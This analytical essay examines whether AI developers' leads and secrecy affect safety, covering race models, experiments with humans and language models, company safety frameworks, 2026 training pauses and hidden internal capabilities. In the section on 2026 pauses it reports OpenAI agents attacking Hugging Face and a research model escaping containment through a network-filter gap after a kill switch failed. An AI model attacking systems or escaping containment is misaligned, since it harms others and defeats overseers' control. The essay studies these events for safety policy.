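But a developer that is level with its rival has a fair chance of winning without taking large risks. One that has fallen behind may see no safe way to win, and may gamble on a system it doesn't understand. If most of the danger comes from developers that are behind, helping them catch up could make the race safer.

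### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a model in which either claim can be true. Two states compete for a technology that would give one of them a decisive advantage. Each state has a knowledge level from one to three and may move up a level at the end of each period. More knowledge lets a state build a more powerful version of the technology and makes any given version safer to use. A state at level three has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

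Until then, each state decides in every period whether to wait or to use the technology. At level two, it can use the most powerful version it can build or a weaker version that it understands better. At level one, it has only the weaker version and understands it poorly. Using the technology can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or achieve nothing, in which case the race continues. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e and a disaster is worth −1, where e is enmity. A disaster is always worse than losing, but only slightly if enmity is close to 1.

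Suppose enmity is 0.3, each state has a 25% chance of learning more in each period, and the other settings come from one of Stafford and colleagues' examples. A state that uses the most powerful version it can build runs a 25% risk of disaster, while a level-two state that uses the weaker version runs a 5% risk. As long as one state is behind, both wait. The leader waits because it will probably master the technology first, and the laggard waits because losing is not bad enough to justify the gamble. If the laggard catches up, each state fears that the other will win, so both start using the weaker version. The chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4% if one state starts behind and 9% if they start even.

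A very weak laggard also waits, even if it is hostile, because its technology is too unlikely to work. But a hostile laggard that is fairly capable behaves differently. In a second example, progress is slower, and a level-one state that uses the technology has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If that state has only a 3% chance of winning, a level-two state using an equally powerful version has a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

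The laggard's attempt is nearly four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. But at an enmity of 0.9, it loses 0.9 if defeated and 1 in a disaster, so it has little to lose by trying. The model's equations imply that the laggard makes the attempt only when enmity exceeds about 0.79. The risk of disaster is then 41%, compared with about 7% below that point. If the states are level, the risk stays at about 7% even above it, because each has a safer way to try to win.

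A trailing developer that takes big risks can also make the leader more reckless. If the leader expects its rival to cause a disaster soon, it has a reason to use a more powerful version of its own AI to end the race before that happens.

Stafford and colleagues find similar results when a disaster harms mainly the state that caused it, when no level of knowledge is completely safe, and when more than two states compete. But the model has only three levels of knowledge, so it cannot show how small a gap must be before a laggard becomes careful. The figures also assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium, which real rivals might not do.

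The high-enmity case probably fits governments better than companies, which can usually recover from coming second. A developer that is behind could therefore be cautious in a commercial race but reckless in a military one.

### When safer technology invites more risk

Safety research can also change what states are willing to do. In the earlier example, enmity is 0.3 and the most powerful version carries a 25% risk of disaster. If researchers reduce that risk to 16%, states that had been waiting use their most powerful version at once, and the chance that a race with one state behind ends in disaster rises from about 4% to 17%. Even if researchers reduce the risk of each attempt to 10%, the overall chance is still about 11%.

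This is risk compensation, in which people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Stafford and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons, which major military powers have hesitated to field for fear of terrible mistakes. If the weapons became somewhat more reliable, governments might deploy them while they were still dangerous.

This qualifies Bostrom's view that sharing safety techniques is unambiguously good. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety result until it makes a powerful technology much safer. Researchers might also do more good by improving a weaker version, so that states choose it over the stronger one. Sharing is less likely to backfire when enmity is high, because states may already be using their most powerful version, and an improvement then makes that version safer.

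AI companies already release highly capable models every few months, so better safeguards often protect people from systems that would have come out anyway. Risk compensation matters more for systems a company is holding back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for managing severe risks, bars the company from deploying a model with dangerous capabilities until safeguards reduce the risk enough. Better safeguards can therefore lead to an earlier release. Whether the public is safer depends on how much danger remains once the company decides the safeguards are sufficient.

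### People playing a race game

The model describes what rational states would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a simpler race. They paired online participants, each of whom ran an imaginary company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half.

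Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything earned in the game. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers did not.

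The researchers' main preregistered hypotheses were that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that choices in a separate gambling task would predict how people played. The data supported neither. In the main analysis, which covered 338 participants from the second round onwards, people in both the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%.

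The prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win. Even in the 90% group, that move creates only a 10% risk of a setback and brings an expected 99 points, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had. In one analysis, an opponent's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.3, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

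The evidence on falling behind is weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant when the researchers accounted for players' first-round choices (p = 0.048), and not significant when they didn't (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

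These findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers did not commit to testing them before they saw the data. Anyone who examines enough relationships will find some that look convincing by chance, so an exploratory result can justify a new experiment but should carry less weight than a successful prediction. The effect of an opponent's move seems better supported than the effect of falling behind, because it appears in several versions of the analysis. But in a version that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others, the estimate was less than half as large and fell just short of statistical significance.

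Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a player who chooses Unsafe moves ahead faster. A new experiment could test the effect of falling behind by giving randomly chosen players a head start. All players in this experiment could see their opponent's moves, progress and accumulated risk, so a new experiment could also test the effect of openness by hiding progress from some pairs.

The game also had no shared disaster. A reckless player could lose their own points but could not destroy their opponent's, so nobody had to decide whether to risk harming both sides to avoid defeat. The experiment therefore did not test that choice, which is central to Stafford and colleagues' model.

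### Language models playing the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game and compared their choices with those of 340 of the human participants. Over the first five rounds, the humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%.

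GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but an average doesn't show how much individual players differ. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found humans in all eleven. GPT-5-nano followed one of three mostly safe patterns in 95% of its games. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so it responded to risk much more sharply than people did.

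In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last, perhaps because it was taking risks to catch up. When the researchers described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. This is probably because players who often choose Unsafe tend to take the lead, a problem that also affects the human results. For GPT-5.4-nano, position made little difference under either description.

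Among the models that received all six descriptions, replacing the most cautious description with the most risk-seeking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. A company that let such models make safety decisions could therefore change their behaviour greatly by rewording their instructions.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a comprehension test, an eighth, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the game only 22% of the time. The seven main models did not take this test, though they may have done better. Their play is poor evidence about how human executives would behave, and it shows no general tendency for laggards to gamble.

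### Shortened testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on its newest models from months to days, and linked the change to competition. Its sources were unnamed people who knew about the tests. METR, which evaluated OpenAI's o3 model before its release that month, said publicly that it had done the evaluation in a relatively short time. METR's statement is first-hand but covers only one outside evaluation.

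OpenAI's own documents show a narrower change. Its framework calls for automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases, backed by slower expert investigations when its safety advisers want more evidence. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report, described the greater reliance on automation as a way to speed up product development. OpenAI explained that better reasoning methods let it improve models more often, and did not say that rivals had forced it to test faster.

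Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, since software can run many checks at once. To find out whether close competition reduces testing, researchers would need records for many models showing how long each company tested, what it left out and how close its rivals were. The public reports fit the claim that competition reduces safety work, but they can't show whether developers who are ahead or behind cut more.

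### Permission to follow a less careful rival

OpenAI's framework also contains a written rule for responding to a rival with weaker safeguards. The rule applies if another company develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and does not protect it comparably. OpenAI may then reduce its own requirements for that kind of capability, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that the rival has done this
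- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim

The clause allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has done so. Its conditions also limit a downward spiral. If two companies had the same clause and applied it honestly, the more careful one could weaken its safeguards but would have to keep them stronger than the other's. The less careful company could not cite that change as a reason to lower its own standards. But a third company with very weak safeguards could allow both of them to weaken theirs.

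The condition about overall risk may be hard to apply. If a rival already offers a dangerous capability, one more company offering it may add little harm, but several companies could each reach that conclusion and together add a lot of harm. The framework also lets OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' models in their ordinary assessments, so a rival's behaviour can influence a release even if OpenAI does not invoke the special clause.

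OpenAI's announcement of the policy, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival's release of a dangerous system, while the framework itself also covers development. OpenAI would struggle to confirm what a rival had built internally unless the rival disclosed it. More openness about capabilities and safeguards would make the clause on rivals easier to apply properly, but might also make it easier to invoke.

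The clause dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still directed readers to the April 2025 policy. The rewrite may change or remove the clause.

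Like OpenAI, Anthropic has written such a rule. A footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

Companies can also add safeguards in a close race. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and early signs that Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability, OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and security in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Constantin estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI also paused some frontier training. It had strong competitors at the time, but it had also just suffered an embarrassing security failure, so this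 case cannot show how it would have behaved without one.

### What this means for publishing methods

Publishing a method usually narrows the gap between developers. In a hostile race, this can lead a trailing developer that was too weak to compete by taking safety risks to start taking them. It can also help a more capable trailing developer catch up with the leader, which gives it less reason to take such risks. Stafford and colleagues expect greater openness to have both effects. They also warn that a leader with only a temporary advantage may take more risks to use it before it disappears.

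A single published method is more likely to narrow a gap than to close it. If several developers are behind, a publication that lets the closest one catch up with the leader could also bring a more distant one near enough to gamble by cutting safety corners.

The risk also depends on whether publication makes the laggard safer as well as more capable. In the model, extra knowledge does both, but a published training method may not explain how to control the finished system. Suppose enmity is 0.85 and a published method raises the weaker version of the technology's chance of winning by two percentage points, whichever state uses it, without making it safer. With the settings from the second example, this could raise a laggard's chance of winning on each attempt from 1% to 3%. The laggard would then start to gamble, and the risk of the race ending in disaster would rise from about 8% to 41%.

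Publishing safety techniques along with the method could reduce this danger. It would help most if the laggard were already willing to use its most powerful system. If the laggard had been avoiding using that system, a small improvement in safety might instead lead it to start.

For companies that fear a catastrophe much more than second place, the model gives some support to the worry about close races. Bringing rivals level can increase the danger, though only modestly in the examples above. For governments that see a rival's victory as almost as bad as a catastrophe, a medium-sized gap may be the most dangerous. The safest outcome would then be for publication to bring the laggard level, or for secrecy to keep it too far behind to gamble on cutting corners. Both are hard to arrange, and Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing hostility, which never increases the risk in their model,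 may work better than trying to manage the gap.

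## Whether developers with a lead use it for caution

The gap between developers matters much less if the leader never slows down. A developer with a nine-month lead could spend six of those months on safeguards, as the case for secrecy assumes it will, or on building the next model. AI companies have delayed training or releases several times, most often in 2026, and these cases give some evidence of what leaders do.

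### Telling a safety delay from other delays

A company may hold back a model for reasons other than caution. It may lack the chips to serve the model, the model may not be good enough to sell, or a regulator may object. Google opened its Bard chatbot to people in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not launch it in the European Union until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information. Google did not choose that four-month delay, so it isn't evidence of voluntary caution.

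The best evidence that developers use a lead for caution would be a case where one believed it was ahead, could have sold or trained a model immediately, and held back to do safety work it would otherwise have skipped. Outsiders would also need to see how it used the time. A delay after an accident is weaker evidence, because customers, officials and staff would probably demand one even from a company in last place.

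A company can also delay a release without slowing its research. If it uses the unreleased model to help build the next one, it gives up revenue but little of its lead, and the gap between its internal and released models grows.

### GPT-4 and Google's chatbots

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In the model's system card, the company wrote that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions, partly because it worried that racing would lower safety standards. Some of this work must have started before training ended, since the release came only about seven months later. More than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour. By OpenAI's own measure, the finished model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content.

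OpenAI appears to have been ahead when it delayed GPT-4 for months of testing, and people would have paid for the model sooner. The delay is probably the best early example of a leader using its time for safety. But training from human feedback also made the model more useful, so OpenAI would have wanted some of those months anyway. Microsoft put GPT-4 into Bing in February, before the official release. About halfway through the testing, OpenAI also launched ChatGPT with an older model, which intensified the race more than the delay eased it.

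OpenAI had also asked forecasters how to release GPT-4 without speeding up the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would help, but OpenAI released it without that delay.

Google was slower to release its chatbots. It described Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but did not let the public try LaMDA until August 2022, and then only in limited demonstrations. Google was probably at least as advanced as OpenAI in chatbots. Its researchers used part of the time to train LaMDA to give safer and better-supported answers. But Google also had a search business to protect. In December 2022 CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led AI research there, had told staff that wrong answers carried more reputational risk for Google than for a small start-up.

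Google's restraint ended when a competitor overtook it. Google announced Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and *The New York Times* reported in January 2023 that it planned to speed up its reviews and "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

This case somewhat supports withholding methods, because OpenAI built its models on the transformer, which Google had published. If Google had kept the transformer secret, it might have had longer before a rival pressured it to act. But much of Google's caution seems to have been meant to protect a profitable product. A company with that motive may hold back until a rival threatens it, without using the time to solve the harder safety problems.

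### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026. It first paused after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources towards safety during its August pause. According to Liu's *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy. It then resumed some of this training but kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs. It designed its new monitoring to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity.

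Altman said the pause would affect later releases, not the models OpenAI expected to launch soon. The company released GPT-6 Astra the following month.

Then, on September 20, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap it found in the network's filters, and OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company again paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. On September 28 it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which made unauthorized behaviour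 a bigger concern.

A model that ignores its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix GPT-6.1 Astra. The training pauses are harder to explain commercially, because they delayed future models when investors, Liu reports, were already disappointed with OpenAI's growth. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion.

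But OpenAI slowed down after accidents, while at least one strong rival was close or ahead. This is an encouraging sign that companies are willing to stop, but it suggests that frightening incidents do more than leads to make them cautious. If so, protecting a lead through secrecy would produce less extra safety work than Bostrom's example implies.

Outsiders also have trouble checking why a company paused. Liu reports that some online commentators suspected marketing, and others feared that companies would start blaming safety when a training run went badly. OpenAI's incidents make a safety motive more believable, but they don't show how much of each delay was due to safety.

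In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations instead of the public, so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers had a similar model. This was costly for Anthropic because customers wanted the model. But its staff could still use the model, so the restriction did not necessarily slow the company's research.

### The calls for pacing

In late July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported a day or so later that more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta had signed it.

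According to Notebookcheck, the letter's signatories wanted a way to slow AI development everywhere, with verification, if AI systems became able to automate AI research. The letter did not ask anyone to stop. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organized it, and OpenAI and Anthropic later supported it as companies. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, went further than the letter and compared rapid self-improvement in AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

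Amodei made a more specific proposal in September. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet in six to twelve months. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate on standards and speed, and that governments seek an agreement with China.

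Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Coordinating on speed would require agreement from other companies and, because of antitrust law, probably help from the government. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a reasonable goal, but the case for secrecy depends on a leader being willing to give up some of its advantage.

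OpenAI's leaders also called for caution. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

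Pachocki suggested basing common limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they could better understand and monitor such models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) welcome the idea but warn that developers could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

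A company could pause on its own, without waiting for an agreement, and see whether others follow. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which the company stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety and products, and resumes if its rivals keep going. This puts only part of its lead at risk, and the company can define the pause to suit its own teams. However, it is hard to tell whether rivals have responded. Irving points out that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence, so it may be difficult to persuade them to accept even a conditional pause.

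This resembles the pacing equilibrium in race models, where each firm slows down because it expects the other to. None of the calls is evidence that a leader would slow down for long if its rivals did not.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of data.) The company had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security, and it wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

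Anthropic's six-week pretraining pause is a better test of the premise than OpenAI's pauses because Anthropic was at or near the front of the field and, by Amodei's account, chose to wait before anything went wrong. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

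One reader of that post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its chips for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that if the pause were fake, an employee would probably expose it after so public an announcement. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as part of the normal training cycle.

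Anthropic may also have lost less ground by delaying than it otherwise would have, because OpenAI had paused its own training twice since August.

Anthropic will also, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Amodei proposed a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The purpose is to slow the cycle in which each AI model helps build a better one.

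Critics thought this was far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's AI from a dangerous system, in which case six waits would add up to 84 days.

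### Why six weeks may buy only two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group used a model of how AI speeds up its own development, in which researchers, chips and AI tools produce better methods, which then produce better AI tools. Forecasters can use this kind of model to compare when a capability arrives with and without a delay. The group reports a median because many of the inputs are uncertain, which leads to a wide range of possible results.

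METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures to revise an important input to their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferring that AI was already making progress about 1.7 times as fast. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

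The delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's research continues. During the six weeks, its staff can still look for better algorithms, run smaller experiments and improve existing models, with help from the AI they already have. Anthropic can use what they learn when pretraining starts in January. It mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers if it had arrived earlier.

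Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one does. Having it 42 days late would then set research back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. The 6% is only an illustration. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same delay would set research back by 42 days.

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. The model also covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, which leaves out other effects of the delay. Anthropic may still lose six weeks of sales from its next product, and it may have much better security by the time it has a more valuable AI model to steal. So the delay could be expensive for Anthropic and useful for safety even if it does almost nothing to slow the race.

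The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the group's model because it applies to every new frontier model, including later ones that would speed up research much more. If Anthropic followed it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates generously assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

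*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. During a wait, researchers can keep using the best model that has already completed its own wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Neither rule would provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to use for alignment work.

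Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay the period of rapid self-improvement by a year. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this research before the cap. It would give up much more of its research speed than Anthropic has given up, but it could use the freed computing power for safety research and to earn money serving customers.

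All these figures come from one group's model and depend on how quickly AI takes over research. The comparison between policies is probably more reliable than the dates. A company that delays one training run but continues its other research will lose much less time than the delay lasts.

### How much of a lead a developer might spend

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described how much time different levels of political and corporate will might provide. In Plan A, a strong international agreement allows a slowdown of perhaps ten years. In Plan B, the American government treats a longer lead as a national security priority, which leaves one to three years to reduce the risk of misaligned AI.

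Plan C is closest to the situation Bostrom had in mind. The leading company is two to nine months ahead of less careful rivals and is willing to use much of that lead for safety, without much help from government. In Plan D, the leader does not take the danger very seriously. Perhaps 10 to 30 employees do, and they get about 3% of the company's computing power to work on it. Greenblatt thought Plan D was more likely than Plan C.

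Withholding methods matters most in Plan C, because the company can use most of an extra month of lead for safety work. In Plan D, the company would use nearly all of any extra time to become more capable. The small safety team might still benefit from a slower race, but a longer lead would not by itself slow the race.

Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 falls between the two. If its delay set it back six weeks, it gave up about 15% to 70% of a lead of two to nine months. On the AI Futures Project's estimate, it gave up at most about 5%. Neither figure counts the researchers Anthropic moved to safety work, and that move may matter more than the delay.

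Anthropic might use more of its lead for caution later. Safety work may be more useful on a more capable model, so a careful company could have good reason to save its lead for the most dangerous stage. But a company that never intended to slow down could give the same reason, and outsiders could not tell the two apart until that stage arrived.

A developer with a lead has reasons to extend it before pausing. A longer lead makes a later pause safer, attracts customers and investors, and gives the company more influence over its rivals' safety practices. Developers also lose more progress by pausing as AI does more of the research. If a company is advancing at twice its historical rate, it loses as much progress in a one-month pause as it used to make in two months.

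Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the company's record mixed. In his view, it sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has the choice forced on it by circumstances. He also argues that Anthropic could encourage better practices from second place or a tie for first, so it doesn't need to race to stay ahead.

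Even a company that wants to use its lead for safety work has to guess how long that lead is. If it plans for the worst case, it may do less safety work than it has time for, but if it overestimates its lead, a rival may overtake it partway through the work.

Companies could reduce this uncertainty by disclosing how they use their computing power and letting auditors check the figures, as Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Each company could then see how much computing power its rivals used for capability research without learning their methods. The audited figures could also show whether a company that announced a delay had moved chips to safety work or to a different kind of capability research.

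But time and computing power do not guarantee better safeguards. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

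More capable models will gradually remove the protection that METR thought mattered most. The delay to January can make up for that only if Anthropic has safeguards that would work on a stronger model by the time the delay ends. The outside evaluators who have begun working inside the company may be able to judge whether those safeguards are in place before training starts.

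## Whether secrecy hides progress and produces sudden jumps

Only a few outside evaluators can examine the models that Anthropic uses internally. Everyone else judges an AI company mainly by its products, so they miss any improvements since the last release. Suppose a company finds five ways to make training more efficient in a year, and each gets 20% more out of the same chips. If it waits until it has all five before releasing a model, outsiders see one jump of about 150% (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5) instead of five steps of 20%.

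The internal gap is the difference between a developer's best internal system and its best public one. Outsiders usually learn the size of this gap when the developer releases a new system, but a leak or an accident can also reveal it. When OpenAI's research model escaped in September 2026, for example, competitors learned something about what its unreleased systems could do.

Jumps are dangerous in a race because they leave little time to respond. A rival that thought it was even with the leader may drop planned tests, and officials may have weeks to write rules they had expected to spend a year on. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities also make it harder for companies to keep one another to a safe pace.

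### What six hidden months could contain

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model has about a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured in hours of skilled human work. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the time horizon reflects how hard a task is, not how long the model works, and that agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. Most of the tasks involve software and have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

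*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, a company whose internal models are six months ahead of its public ones would have internal horizons about 3.2 times as long (2^(6/3.6)). A public horizon of 27 hours would then mean an internal one of about 86 hours, or nearly eleven working days instead of a little over three.

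This is only an illustration, since it assumes that the public trend also holds inside the company and uses an invented six-month gap. The factor of 3.2 is more reliable than the figures in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the internal figure anywhere from 37 to almost 200 hours.

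Equal multiples of an AI's time horizon may not be equal amounts of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely increases between tasks that take people about two minutes and tasks that take them about thirty. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

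Extrapolation can also make a hidden model look far more useful than it is. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Models do worst where success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A rival that knows a developer's internal models are ahead, but not what they can do, could therefore easily overestimate the gap and panic.

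### How far ahead the internal models are

According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months, about three months longer than it held back GPT-4 after pretraining. Redwood's author thinks companies now release models soon after training and testing them, largely because of competition, so their staff learn about new abilities only slightly before the public. If that is right, a close race keeps this head start short. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* puts more weight on the months that models still spend in internal use before release.

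Anthropic provided the most detailed recent evidence when it showed METR's staff the scores of its unreleased models for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks these models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The public models alone leave that possibility open. Including the unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration of Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

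That is a small correction, since outsiders who relied on the earlier published figure would have missed METR's estimate by much less than its margin of error. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

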